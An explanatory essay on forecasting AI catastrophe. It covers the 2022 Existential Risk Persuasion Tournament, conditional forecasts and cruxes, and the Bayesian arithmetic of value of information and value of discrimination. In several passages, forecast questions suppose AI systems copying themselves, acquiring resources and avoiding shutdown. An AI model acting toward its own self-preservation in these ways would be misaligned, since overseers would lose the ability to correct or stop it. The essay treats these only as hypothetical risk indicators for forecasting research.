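# Should near-term AI milestones change long-run forecasts of AI catastrophe?

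## The disagreement about AI catastrophe and the hope that events will settle it

Forecasts of AI catastrophe are estimates of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause human extinction, or a disaster of similar size, by some future date, most often 2100. Among people who have studied the question at length, some put the chance near 20% and others near 0.1%. That range is too wide to be much help to a government deciding how tightly to regulate AI, or to a charity deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe.

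One proposal for narrowing the disagreement is to watch near-term indicators, or milestones. These are events or measurements that people can check soon (here usually by 2030) and that might bear on the long-run danger, such as whether AI systems pass certain tests or whether outside evaluators find that some system has a dangerous ability. The long-run question is called the ultimate question, or U. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, is the main study of the proposal. It defines U as whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a collapse in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

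### What a 20% chance of catastrophe means

A probability here is a degree of belief. A forecaster who says 20% thinks the catastrophe is about as likely as drawing one particular card from a shuffled pack of five; 0.1% corresponds to one card in a thousand. For ordinary events, researchers can check such numbers by comparing many forecasts with what happened. For example, a weather service's 20% forecasts are well calibrated if it rains on about one in five of the days they cover. Nobody can run that check on human extinction, because it can happen at most once and would leave no one to compare the forecasts with the outcome.

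Reaching 2100 without an AI catastrophe would do little to settle the disagreement. A forecaster who had put the risk at 0.1% would have given that outcome a probability of 99.9%, and one who had put it at 20% would have given it 80%. The outcome would therefore favor the lower forecast by only 99.9 to 80, or about five to four. By then, the decisions that the forecasts should have informed would be decades old.

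There is also some doubt about the numbers themselves. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist who helps run the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), described a survey in which members of the public first gave a median 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. After the same people saw a list of rare events with their known probabilities, the median fell to one in 30 million. The second figure may be no better than the first, because in a follow-up several people picked the lowest number on whatever list they saw. FRI had not yet tried this on experts or practiced forecasters, who probably handle small probabilities more consistently. Still, part of the gap between 0.1% and 20% could come from how people use small numbers and have little to do with AI.

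### The 2022 tournament

The most systematic record of the disagreement comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which researchers affiliated with FRI ran from June through October 2022. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal written before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) described a trade-off in choosing questions for such a project. Questions about the far future are plainly relevant, but the answers can't be scored for decades, while questions about next year resolve quickly but are of debatable relevance. They wanted to mix the two, and they placed a good deal of hope in early-warning indicators, which are short-range questions with a plausible link to a long-run danger.

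The tournament drew 169 people. Roughly half were superforecasters, generalists who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting competitions, mostly on geopolitical questions with horizons of two years or less. The others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate or existential risk in general. The experts were volunteers, and Karger calls them a convenience sample. They were also more involved than the superforecasters in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in existential risks. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), a reader quotes the full report, which found that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

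Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then revised them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and again in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team looked at other teams' conclusions. Everyone answered questions about catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. Together, they wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts.

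The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022), offered between $2,000 and $10,000 depending on engagement and accuracy. For short-run questions, the organizers held money in escrow for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. They used reciprocal scoring for the distant dates because a bonus payable in 2100 would motivate nobody. Each participant gave a personal forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and the organizers rewarded the closest predictions. In an earlier experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people asked to predict superforecasters' answers to short-run questions did about as well as people paid for accuracy itself, and both groups did better than people with no reward. It is unknown whether that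 holds for questions about 2100, and for long-run questions the organizers mostly report the personal forecasts, which carried no reward. Teammates also voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners got cash prizes.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), Scott Alexander considered the worry that forecasters might understate the risk of extinction, since nobody could collect on a correct prediction of it. The tournament's design reduces that worry somewhat, because most of the money depended on other things.

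Rose Hadshar, writing with FRI, gives the median forecasts for AI. "Catastrophe" here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means a population below 5,000. These thresholds are looser than the ones Rosenberg and colleagues later chose for U.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
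| AI catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 is almost six times the superforecasters', and their probability of extinction from AI is about eight times as high. But both groups put the probability of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, near 0.004%. Geology and astronomy provide a long record of such events, and no comparable record exists for AI.

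Months of discussion did little to close the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the superforecasters' median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5% in the first, private round to 0.38% at the end, while the experts' fell from 6% to 3%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger was wary of attributing even this narrowing to persuasion, since news about AI safety may have reassured the experts in the meantime. Dropouts also complicate the comparison, because 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters left before the end. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, that neither side materially moved the other.

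The quality of the arguments varied. Karger recalled that one expert based a forecast on the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence at all. Some participants blamed the format, which had them argue in comment threads with mostly anonymous teammates who might take a week to reply.

### Agreement about the near future

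The organizers later compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, looking for short-run questions on which the two groups gave different answers. They found few, which made the persistent disagreement about catastrophe puzzling. The report describes "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators."

Experts and superforecasters also broadly agreed about what AI systems would be able to do, but much less about how those systems would affect the world. The experts expected an AI system to first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. For AI having written three *New York Times* bestsellers, the dates were 2038 and 2050. For a single system that could pass a long, adversarial Turing test (holding a conversation that a determined questioner cannot tell from a human's),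 along with several other feats, Hadshar reports 2046 and 2060. These gaps of five to fourteen years are modest compared with the eightfold difference over extinction. The groups disagreed more about the economy. Superforecasters saw about a 3% chance that world output would grow more than 15% in at least one year by 2100, while experts as a whole said 19% and the handful of AI experts who answered said 25%.

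According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the tournament's organizers wanted to learn whether short-term accuracy goes with particular views about the long term. But if the worried and the unworried expect the same next few years, events in those years can't show which side is right. Karger compared the situation to the early part of a curve, when it is hard to tell whether it will turn out flat or exponential. FRI later scored 38 of the short-range questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall.

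Two people who disagree about AI catastrophe can give an event the same small chance and still both change their minds if it happens.

### Two positions on what events can settle

The hopeful position is that people disagree about AI risk because they disagree about how AI will develop, so they should come to agree as they watch it develop. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, two groups disagree about how soon AI will write code to improve itself, but agree that this would put humanity in serious danger. Their risk forecasts should converge once it happens, or once both groups suppose that it has. The near-agreement over asteroids lends this position some support, since it suggests that the same people can converge when they have data in common. The tournament's short-run results count against the position's simplest version, in which the two sides expect the world of 2030 to look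 visibly different from each other's predictions.

The rival position is that the disagreement concerns something no one will observe by 2030. The two sides may expect similar developments until then but disagree about how capable AI eventually becomes or how well society copes. Or they may disagree about how far to trust a long theoretical argument about something without precedent, or about how fragile the world is in general. The tournament results hint at the last of these. Participants who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates of nuclear and biological risks, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted. Karger sees two possible explanations and no way to choose between them. Some people may be gloomy or cheerful about everything, or they may have a considered view that one kind of vulnerability increases another.

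In the journal article, Karger and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation, that people look for evidence that confirms their views once the risk of an embarrassing result recedes. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried others were. The difference between their long-range and short-range forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who sincerely expect trouble to begin after 2030 would show the same pattern.

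FRI ran a smaller study in 2023 to test these positions. If the hopeful position is right, the two sides should move much closer together when they suppose that a specific near-term event has happened. On the rival view, they should stay about as far apart as before.

### Conditional forecasts and cruxes

For example, Maria and Tom share an old car and disagree about whether it will break down for good within five years. Maria puts the chance at 20% and Tom at 70%. A mechanic will inspect the engine next week. If the mechanic finds a serious fault, Maria would say 60% and Tom 90%. If the report is clean, Maria would say 10% and Tom 50%. These last four numbers are conditional forecasts, the probabilities someone gives to the long-run outcome if a particular event does or does not happen. The inspection is a crux for both of them, meaning a near-term question whose answer would change their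 probability of the long-run outcome. Either result would also narrow the gap between their forecasts, from 50 percentage points to 30 after a serious fault or 40 after a clean report.

Now suppose that Tom is pessimistic because he believes this make of car never lasts, and that no mechanic's report would change his 70% estimate. The inspection is now a crux only for Maria. A clean report would leave them 60 points apart, further than when they started.

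Many questions aren't cruxes for anyone, because the answers wouldn't change anyone's forecast. In their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues invented one example of a crux and one of a question that isn't. In the first, the chance of explosive economic growth is either 45% or 10%, depending on how well AI systems score on a set of programming problems by 2030. In the second, the chance is 15% whether or not the Red Sox win the World Series.

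After the tournament closed, the researchers surveyed participants and asked for a few conditional forecasts. Participants were to suppose that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labor, had arrived by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median chance of extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% for AI extinction in the same people's tournament forecasts. For AI experts it was 6%, compared with 2%. These figures are only a rough guide to the effect of near-term milestones, because the survey offered no rewards and worded extinction a little differently, and 2070 is not near-term.

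Whether this event would change much depends on the measure. The superforecasters' own forecast rises more than fourfold and the experts' rises threefold. The disagreement between the two groups grows in percentage points, from about 1.8 to 5, but falls as a ratio, from about nine to six. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the choice of measure depends on how someone will use the forecasts. Anyone multiplying a probability by the damage a disaster would do will care about ratios, because a tenfold difference in the forecast is a tenfold difference in expected damage. Percentage points matter more to a policymaker who wants to keep the risk below some fixed level, such as 5%.

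## How far one event can move a long-run probability

Arithmetic limits how much a forecaster can expect to learn from a single event. The limits apply to a coherent forecaster, someone whose probabilities are consistent with each other and who revises them by the standard rules. Real people often fall short of this, but anyone who expects to exceed the limits has made a mistake in their numbers.

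### Bayes' rule in odds form

The standard rule for revising a probability is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow in odds. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4 and 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. Write P(C|U) for the probability of an event C if the catastrophe U is coming, and P(C|not U) for its probability if no catastrophe is coming. A forecaster who learns that C has happened should then calculate:

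new odds of U = old odds of U × [P(C|U) ÷ P(C|not U)]

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the event is in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't.

Raising a forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% moves the odds from 1:999 to 1:99, about a tenfold increase. To justify that change, an event must be about ten times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Going from 0.1% to 20% takes a likelihood ratio of about 250.

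Many impressive milestones have a ratio far below ten. Suppose a forecaster thinks an AI system has a 90% chance of passing some very hard exam by 2030 if catastrophe is coming, and an 80% chance if it isn't. Because the forecaster expects a pass in either case, the ratio is only 1.125, and a pass would raise a forecast of 20% to 22%, or one of 0.1% to 0.11%.

The same evidence can move a forecast a little or a lot, depending on the starting probability. A likelihood ratio of ten moves one forecaster from 0.1% to 1%, and another from 20% to 71%. Three such events in a row would move the first forecaster from 0.1% to 1%, then to 9%, then to 50%, but only if each event adds new evidence. Three evaluators who report the same fault in the same AI system give little more evidence than one.

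The likelihood ratio reflects everything an event reveals, which may differ from what the event causes. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of new AI regulations, which might make AI safer but might pass only because AI had developed in alarming ways. Someone could therefore become more worried after seeing such a law without believing that the law does harm.

### Today's forecast as an average of later ones

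Maria's forecast for the old car was 20% before the inspection, and would be 60% after a serious fault or 10% after a clean report. Those three numbers imply a fourth, because they fit together only if she gives the serious fault a 20% chance. (A fifth of 60% plus four fifths of 10% is 20%.)

The general rule comes from splitting the catastrophe into two cases, one in which C happens and one in which it doesn't:

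P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

P(U|C) and P(U|not C) are the forecasts the person will hold once they know the answer. Today's forecast is therefore the average of their possible later forecasts, weighted by probability. This is called the conservation of expected evidence, and it holds for any number of possible answers and any later date. A coherent forecaster can be nearly sure of changing their mind, but the possible rises and falls, weighted by probability, must balance. When there are only two possible answers, if a large rise is possible but unlikely, a small fall must be likely.

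This limits the chance skeptics can give to a large rise in their own forecast. Suppose someone's forecast is 0.1%, and let q be the chance that it will reach 1% or more. Those futures contribute at least q × 1% to the average, and the other futures contribute at least zero. Since the average is 0.1%, q can be at most 10%. By the same calculation, the chance of reaching 5% is at most 2%, and the chance of reaching 20% is at most 0.5%.

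The ceiling also covers forecasts that reach 1% and later fall back. If the forecaster writes down their forecast on the day it first reaches 1%, or on the last day if it never does, the average of what they might write down is still 0.1%. The same argument therefore applies.

The chance that a forecast of 0.1% will rise to 1% is usually well below the 10% ceiling, because reaching that ceiling requires the forecast to drop to zero in every other case. If it would otherwise drop only to 0.05%, the chance of reaching 1% is about 5%. If it would drop only to 0.09%, the chance is about 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues list this ceiling among the possible reasons questions about the years to 2030 explained so little of the disagreement in their study. Their median skeptic started at 0.1%, and so could not coherently have expected to move far.

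A worried forecaster can coherently put a much higher probability on a large change. Someone whose forecast is 20% can think there is as much as an 81% chance that it will fall to 1% or lower, provided that it would rise to 100% in the remaining cases. So it is consistent to be worried about AI now and to think the worry will probably fade.

### Alice's question

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a good question with an imaginary forecaster named Alice, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that, by 2030, AI will show behavior aimed at copying itself and avoiding shutdown. If that happens, her forecast of catastrophe would rise to 28%.

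We can use the averaging rule to calculate Alice's forecast if AI doesn't show this behavior. The cases in which AI does show it contribute 0.35 × 28%, or 9.8 percentage points, to her overall 20%. The other 65% of cases must contribute the remaining 10.2 points, so her forecast in those cases is 10.2 ÷ 0.65, or about 15.7%.

Her numbers also imply a 49% chance of seeing the behavior if catastrophe is coming and a 31.5% chance if it isn't. Her likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.6, far short of the ten that a skeptic would need to get from 0.1% to 1%. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that this question would be about as informative for Alice as some of the highest-ranked questions in their study were for the concerned group.

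The update Alice expects beforehand differs from the one she makes once she knows the answer. In 2023, she sees a 35% chance that her probability will rise by 8 points and a 65% chance that it will fall by 4.3. These cancel out, so she expects no change on average, although the average size of the change, ignoring its direction, is about 5.6 points. By 2031 she will have made one of the two updates, and what she expected in 2023 will no longer matter. Value of information (VOI) measures how much a forecaster expects to learn, so it applies before the answer is known.

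### Why a red flag can be a poor crux

In some discussions of AI risk, people use "crux" for any event that would greatly change their minds, however unlikely. Rosenberg and colleagues call such an event a "red flag" if it would raise the forecast. They use "crux" only for questions that still matter after accounting for how likely each answer is.

One of their red flags was a pair of AI-caused disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. The median skeptic gave this a 0.25% chance and said it would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1.3%. Suppose one person held all three views. If the disasters happened, this person's forecast would rise thirteenfold. In the other 99.75% of cases, it would fall from 0.1% to 0.097%. The average size of the change is about 0.006 percentage points, or 6% of the starting forecast. For Alice's question, it is 28% of the starting forecast, even though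 neither answer would change her forecast by nearly as large a factor.

The kind of event to look for depends on the purpose. A funder deciding which research questions to pay for wants good cruxes, since red flags will probably not appear and their absence is barely informative. A government writing emergency plans has more use for red flags, because it needs to know in advance which events should make even skeptics reconsider.

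### How much movement to expect in total

The averaging rule also determines how much a forecast should move over its lifetime. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) measures movement by squaring each change and adding the squares. A rise from 20% to 28%, for example, counts as 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.0064. Squaring gives large jumps extra weight, so a single jump of ten points counts ten times as much as ten steps of one point.

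The variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1−p), measures the uncertainty in a current forecast p. It is largest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero when the forecaster is certain. If a forecast's total movement is the sum of its squared changes from now until the answer is known, a coherent forecaster's expected total movement equals today's p(1−p).

To prove this, let p be today's forecast and q the next one, which equals p on average. The expected squared change is then the average of q² minus p². Uncertainty is p − p² today and will on average be p minus the average of q², so it is expected to fall by the same amount. This holds at every step, and no uncertainty remains once the forecaster knows the answer, so the expected squared changes add up to the initial uncertainty, p(1−p).

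Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses. The forecast that both coins will land heads starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to zero, for a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to either zero or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected movement is 3/16, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

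Alice starts at 20%, so her expected total movement is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. Her question about self-copying AI accounts for 0.35 × 0.08² + 0.65 × 0.043², or about 0.0034, which is roughly 2% of the total. Although this question ranks among the better ones, about 98% of her expected movement comes from other evidence and later years.

For a forecaster at 0.1%, the expected total is about 0.001, some 160 times smaller than Alice's. Most of it comes from rare futures in which the forecast climbs high. In the most likely futures, the forecast drifts slightly downward for decades. Augenblick and Rabin show that no single series of very small changes can prove that a forecaster is irrational, so a skeptic who has hardly moved by 2030 may have been closed-minded or may have seen nothing that called for a larger change.

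Large swings can be evidence of a mistake, and they seem to be common. Augenblick and Rabin analyzed the forecasts of more than three thousand people on nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014. On average, the forecasts moved about 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and people who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. Prices in a large sports betting market moved by close to the justified amount once the researchers removed very rapid fluctuations. All of these questions had answers within a few years at most, so the 20% figure may not carry over to forecasts about 2100.

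### When the forecaster expects the danger

Two people can give the same probability of catastrophe and learn very different amounts from the same event if they expect the danger at different times. Suppose Nina and Omar both see a 20% chance that AI will eventually cause a catastrophe. Nina thinks it would come in the 2030s. Omar puts 2 of his 20 percentage points on the 2030s and spreads the other 18 over the following centuries.

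They agree about a certain warning sign. If a catastrophe is coming in the 2030s, the sign has an 80% chance of appearing by 2030. Otherwise it has a 20% chance, whether the catastrophe comes later or never. Bayes' rule then gives these forecasts:

| | Today | If the sign appears by 2030 | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| Omar | 20% | 25% | 19% |

If the sign hasn't appeared by the end of 2030, Nina loses most of her reason to worry, but Omar loses almost none of his, because in most of the futures that worry him he didn't expect to see anything so early. For the same reason, seeing the sign would change his forecast little.

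In the 2023 study, the concerned participants generally expected AI to become dominant much sooner than the skeptics did, so news from the 2020s should matter more to them. But evidence about the speed of progress could also matter a good deal to many of the skeptics, who thought that AI would become very powerful eventually, but not before 2100, the deadline for U. Faster progress might bring the danger forward to before the deadline, and slower progress would have the opposite effect. The median skeptic would have halved a forecast of 0.1% if corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level.

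### Forecasters who expect to become more worried

One skeptic in the 2023 study discovered the averaging rule during a call. Their initial forecast was one in a hundred million, and they asked how likely events in the next seven years were to change it. They thought the chance was maybe 50%, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. Then, they wrote, "the obvious occurred to me: maybe that means my forecast is too low." They raised it tenfold, to one in ten million.

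The reasoning was right about the direction, but it doesn't by itself justify a tenfold increase. If there is a 50% chance that the forecast will rise to ten times the old one and a 50% chance that it will stay the same, today's forecast should be the average, or 5.5 times the old one. A tenfold increase today is correct only if the later forecast would rise to 19 times the old one. The participant could also have kept the old forecast and accepted that seven uneventful years would lower it. That would also have made the forecasts consistent, but only if the participant expected a modest rise, because an event with a 50% chance of happening can't raise a forecast to more than double its present value.

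They later raised the forecast another tenfold, to one in a million, "with frankly very little in the way of logic." People have little basis for choosing between a probability that low and one ten times as large, so the averaging rule may be better at exposing a contradiction than at finding the right forecast.

The same test applies to people who say they will worry about AI when they see real evidence of danger. Waiting for evidence is fine if today's forecast already allows for the chance of seeing it, and if not seeing it would lower the forecast. Suppose a skeptic whose forecast is 0.1% says that a certain demonstration would raise it to 5%, and thinks there is a 10% chance of seeing that demonstration by 2030. That possibility alone contributes 0.5 percentage points, five times the skeptic's current forecast. The skeptic has to raise the forecast now or admit that the demonstration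 is less likely or less persuasive than they said.

When a forecast differs from the average implied by its conditional forecasts, the arithmetic doesn't identify which number is wrong. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (2025), by Molly, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, gives the example of an expert who begins with a quick estimate of 10% for a long-run risk. The expert then considers a related event and estimates the risk with and without it. Weighted by the event's probability, these estimates average 13%. (This would happen with a 25% chance of the event and forecasts of 28% if it occurs and 8% if it doesn't.) Molly treats the mismatch as useful information, since thinking about the event has changed the expert's mind before anything has happened.

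The 2023 study gives only limited evidence on how well its participants passed this test. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for P(U), P(C) and P(U|C) and calculated P(U|not C) from them, so the averaging rule held automatically unless the calculated value was impossible. When it was, they asked the participant to revise the forecasts, and they eventually discarded only six of 647 sets on these grounds. But they would have missed less obvious inconsistencies. For example, a skeptic might have put P(U) at 0.1%, P(C) at 5% and P(U|C) at 1%. Those numbers are possible, but they imply that the skeptic's forecast would fall by almost half if C didn't happen, and participants weren't asked whether they would actually lower their forecasts by the implied amount.

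People may also update differently from how they said they would. In the same study, concerned participants often expected that new AI policies would hardly change their forecasts. Yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the two-month project and gave the growing political and public response to AI as a reason. One went from 60% to 30%, which by Bayes' rule requires evidence about 3.5 times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. It is odd that attention to the problem moved these people so much when the group had expected so little from actual policies, but this doesn't prove they made a mistake, because a surprise can move a coherent forecaster a long way.

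People reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021, *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*). Those settings involved simpler questions than AI risk, but if forecasters treat AI risk the same way, minor news will move them more than it should, and a skeptic who promises to raise their probability tenfold after a convincing demonstration may raise it by much less.

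## How to measure whether a question brings two forecasters together

A forecaster can learn a lot from the answer to a question without moving closer to someone who disagrees. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore scored each question on VOI, which concerns one person, and on value of discrimination (VOD), which is how much of the disagreement between two people the answer should remove on average. The study's main result, that its best question would close about 5% of the gap, is a VOD score expressed as a percentage. The meaning of that figure depends on how the researchers measured disagreement and whose probabilities they used.

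### What one forecaster expects to learn

VOI is based on the logarithmic score, a standard way to grade forecasts. The score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. In base 10, a forecaster who gave the actual outcome a 100% chance scores 0, one who gave it 10% scores −1, and one who gave it 1% scores −2.

Suppose that news changes a forecast of catastrophe from p to q. If the new forecast is right, sticking with the old one would cost the forecaster some points on average. This expected cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

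D(q, p) = q × log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

The divergence is zero if the forecast hasn't changed, and positive otherwise. VOI is its average over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

Alice's forecast would rise from 20% to 28% after a yes, a divergence of 0.0080, or fall to 15.7% after a no, a divergence of 0.0027. With a 35% chance of a yes, her VOI is about 0.0045.

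That number is hard to interpret without comparing it to the highest VOI any question could have. The ideal question is one whose answer would settle whether the catastrophe happens. Alice sees a 20% chance that the answer would raise her forecast to 100%, a gain of log(1 ÷ 0.2), or 0.70 points, and an 80% chance that it would lower her forecast to zero, a gain of 0.097. Her average gain is 0.217. This is the entropy of her forecast, which measures her current uncertainty, and it is the most she could expect to gain from any question. Percent of maximum (POM) is VOI divided by entropy, so the POM of Alice's question is about 2.1%.

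The maximum is much lower for people who are nearly sure. It is about 0.24 for a forecaster at 25% and 0.0034 for one at 0.1%, which is about seventy times smaller. POM makes their scores comparable. For example, a question would score about 5% for a forecaster at 25% if it had a 20% chance of an answer that cut the forecast to 6.2% and an 80% chance of one that raised it to 29.7%.

*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes VOI as mutual information, which measures how far the joint probabilities of two events depart from what they would be if the events were unrelated. For a coherent forecaster, C carries as much information about U as U does about C, so VOI can't exceed the entropy of C either. If a forecaster puts U at 25%, an event with a 1% chance can supply at most a tenth of the maximum VOI, however alarming it would be. This also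 shows why red flags make poor cruxes. The post also warns that C must not share its criteria with U, because otherwise "AI causes a catastrophe and the Red Sox win" would score well.

VOI measures a question's quality as a number, so people can compete to write good questions. The same post describes a session at Manifest, a 2023 conference, where half the room wrote intermediate questions about a long-run outcome and the other half judged them by making forecasts. The judges also scored questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, without knowing which questions came from the model. On average, the model's questions were more informative than the participants', but the contest was very small.

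Elsewhere, "value of information" usually has a different meaning. Jackson (2024), in *voi for Value of Information calculation*, uses the term as decision theory does, for an estimate of what obtaining a particular piece of information would be worth. In that sense, a question that couldn't change any decision has no value, even if its answer would change everyone's forecast.

### What two forecasters disagree about

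To measure the disagreement between two forecasts, p and q, Rosenberg and colleagues add the divergences in both directions. The sum is what each person would gain, in points, by switching to the other's forecast if the other were right. With a little algebra, it becomes:

disagreement = (p − q) × (log odds of p − log odds of q)

The measure of disagreement multiplies the gap between two forecasters' probabilities by the gap between the base-10 logarithms of their odds. For forecasts of 25% and 0.1%, the gaps are 0.249 and 2.52, so the disagreement is 0.63.

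VOD compares the disagreement today with the average disagreement after the answer:

VOD = disagreement now − [w × disagreement if C + (1 − w) × disagreement if not C]

w is the probability of C, which the two people usually disagree about too. The researchers combine the two forecasts by multiplying each person's odds of C together and taking the square root, which gives the geometric mean of the odds. For example, forecasts of 99% and 1% combine to 50%. One reason for using odds is that the combined probabilities of C and not C then add up to 100%, which they wouldn't if the researchers took the geometric mean of the probabilities.

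VOD is positive for a convergent crux and negative for a divergent one. A question can at most remove all of two forecasters' disagreement, so their POM is the VOD divided by their current disagreement.

### Blake and Yael

The study had eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants, which makes 121 possible pairs with one person from each side. The researchers calculated POM for each pair and took the median. The strongest question was whether evaluators will report by the end of 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median pair for that question was a skeptic (alias Blake) and a concerned participant (alias Yael).

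| | Chance of a yes | P(U) today | P(U) after a yes | P(U) after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.28 | 19.20 |
| Disagreement on the study's scale | | 0.493 | 0.696 | 0.401 |

Blake's odds of a yes are 15 to 85, or 0.176, and Yael's are 31.5 to 68.5, or 0.460. The square root of their product is 0.285, which corresponds to a probability of 22.17%. The expected disagreement after the answer is therefore:

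0.2217 × 0.696 + 0.7783 × 0.401 = 0.466

This is 0.026 lower than today's 0.493, a fall of 5.3%. Apart from rounding, it matches the 5.35% that Rosenberg and colleagues report.

They also translate the result into percentage points, and write that the gap would shrink from 22.7 to 21.48, or by 1.22. That figure appears to come from taking 5.35% of 22.7. But a given percentage fall on the study's scale isn't the same percentage fall in the raw gap, because the scale also depends on the odds. Weighting the raw gaps directly gives a smaller change:

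0.2217 × 30.28 + 0.7783 × 19.20 = 21.66

By this calculation, which uses the study's numbers but isn't in the study, the gap shrinks by 1.04 points, or 4.6%. (Using the study's own figure of 30.33 points for the gap after a yes, it shrinks by 1.03 points, or 4.5%.) The correction is small and doesn't change the conclusion.

The 5% reduction in the gap is an average of a likely moderate narrowing and a less likely large widening. If the answer is no, the gap would shrink by 3.5 points, or about 15%. If it is yes, the gap would grow by 7.6 points, or a third, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly react.

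### Where the expected convergence comes from

It may seem odd that anyone can expect the gap to shrink, because the averaging rule implies that Blake and Yael, each using their own probability of a yes, expect their own forecasts to stay the same on average.

The narrowing appears because VOD uses the same probability of a yes for both people. That probability, 22.17%, is 9.3 percentage points lower than Yael's own. Yael's forecast is 11.1 points higher after a yes, the alarming answer, than after a no. Multiplying 9.3% by 11.1 points gives an expected fall of 1.04 points in Yael's forecast, which is nearly all of the narrowing. Blake thinks a yes is less likely than 22.17%, so Blake's forecast should rise, but only by about 0.002 points.

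The general rule is easy to write down. Let s be the worried person's probability of C, t the skeptic's and w the combined one. Call the difference between someone's forecast after a yes and after a no their swing. Then, as long as the worried person remains the more worried of the two:

expected narrowing of the raw gap = (s − w) × worried person's swing + (w − t) × skeptic's swing

If the two people agree about the chance of C, then s, t and w are equal and the expected narrowing is zero. But if they start with different forecasts, any question that matters to at least one of them will have a negative VOD on the study's scale. That happens because the divergence is a convex function, so averaging two pairs of forecasts gives a pair that disagrees no more than the original two did on average. For example, suppose one person would go from 20% to 30% or 10% depending on the answer, the other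 would go from 2% to 3% or 1%, and both think each answer equally likely. The raw gap stays at 18 points on average, but the divergence rises from 0.196 to 0.201.

When the tournament's most and least worried participants agreed on the probability of each answer to a short-run question, no one using those probabilities could expect the answer to bring the two groups' forecasts closer together on average.

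The two forecasters must also disagree about the milestone in the right direction, with the worried person giving a higher probability than the skeptic to the answer that the worried person finds alarming. The study's worst question for convergence was whether several prominent researchers on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would halve their own risk estimates by 2030. A concerned participant, Riley, started at 30% and would drop to 15% after a yes or rise to 33.8% after a no. A skeptic, Claire, would stay at almost exactly zero. Riley gave a yes a 20% chance and Claire gave it 1%, for a combined 4.8%. At that combined probability, Riley's forecast would rise to about 32.9% on average, and the question scores a POM of −10.3%. Riley doesn't expect to become more worried, and the expected gap widens only because the combined probability gives weight to Claire's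 doubt that the researchers will change their minds.

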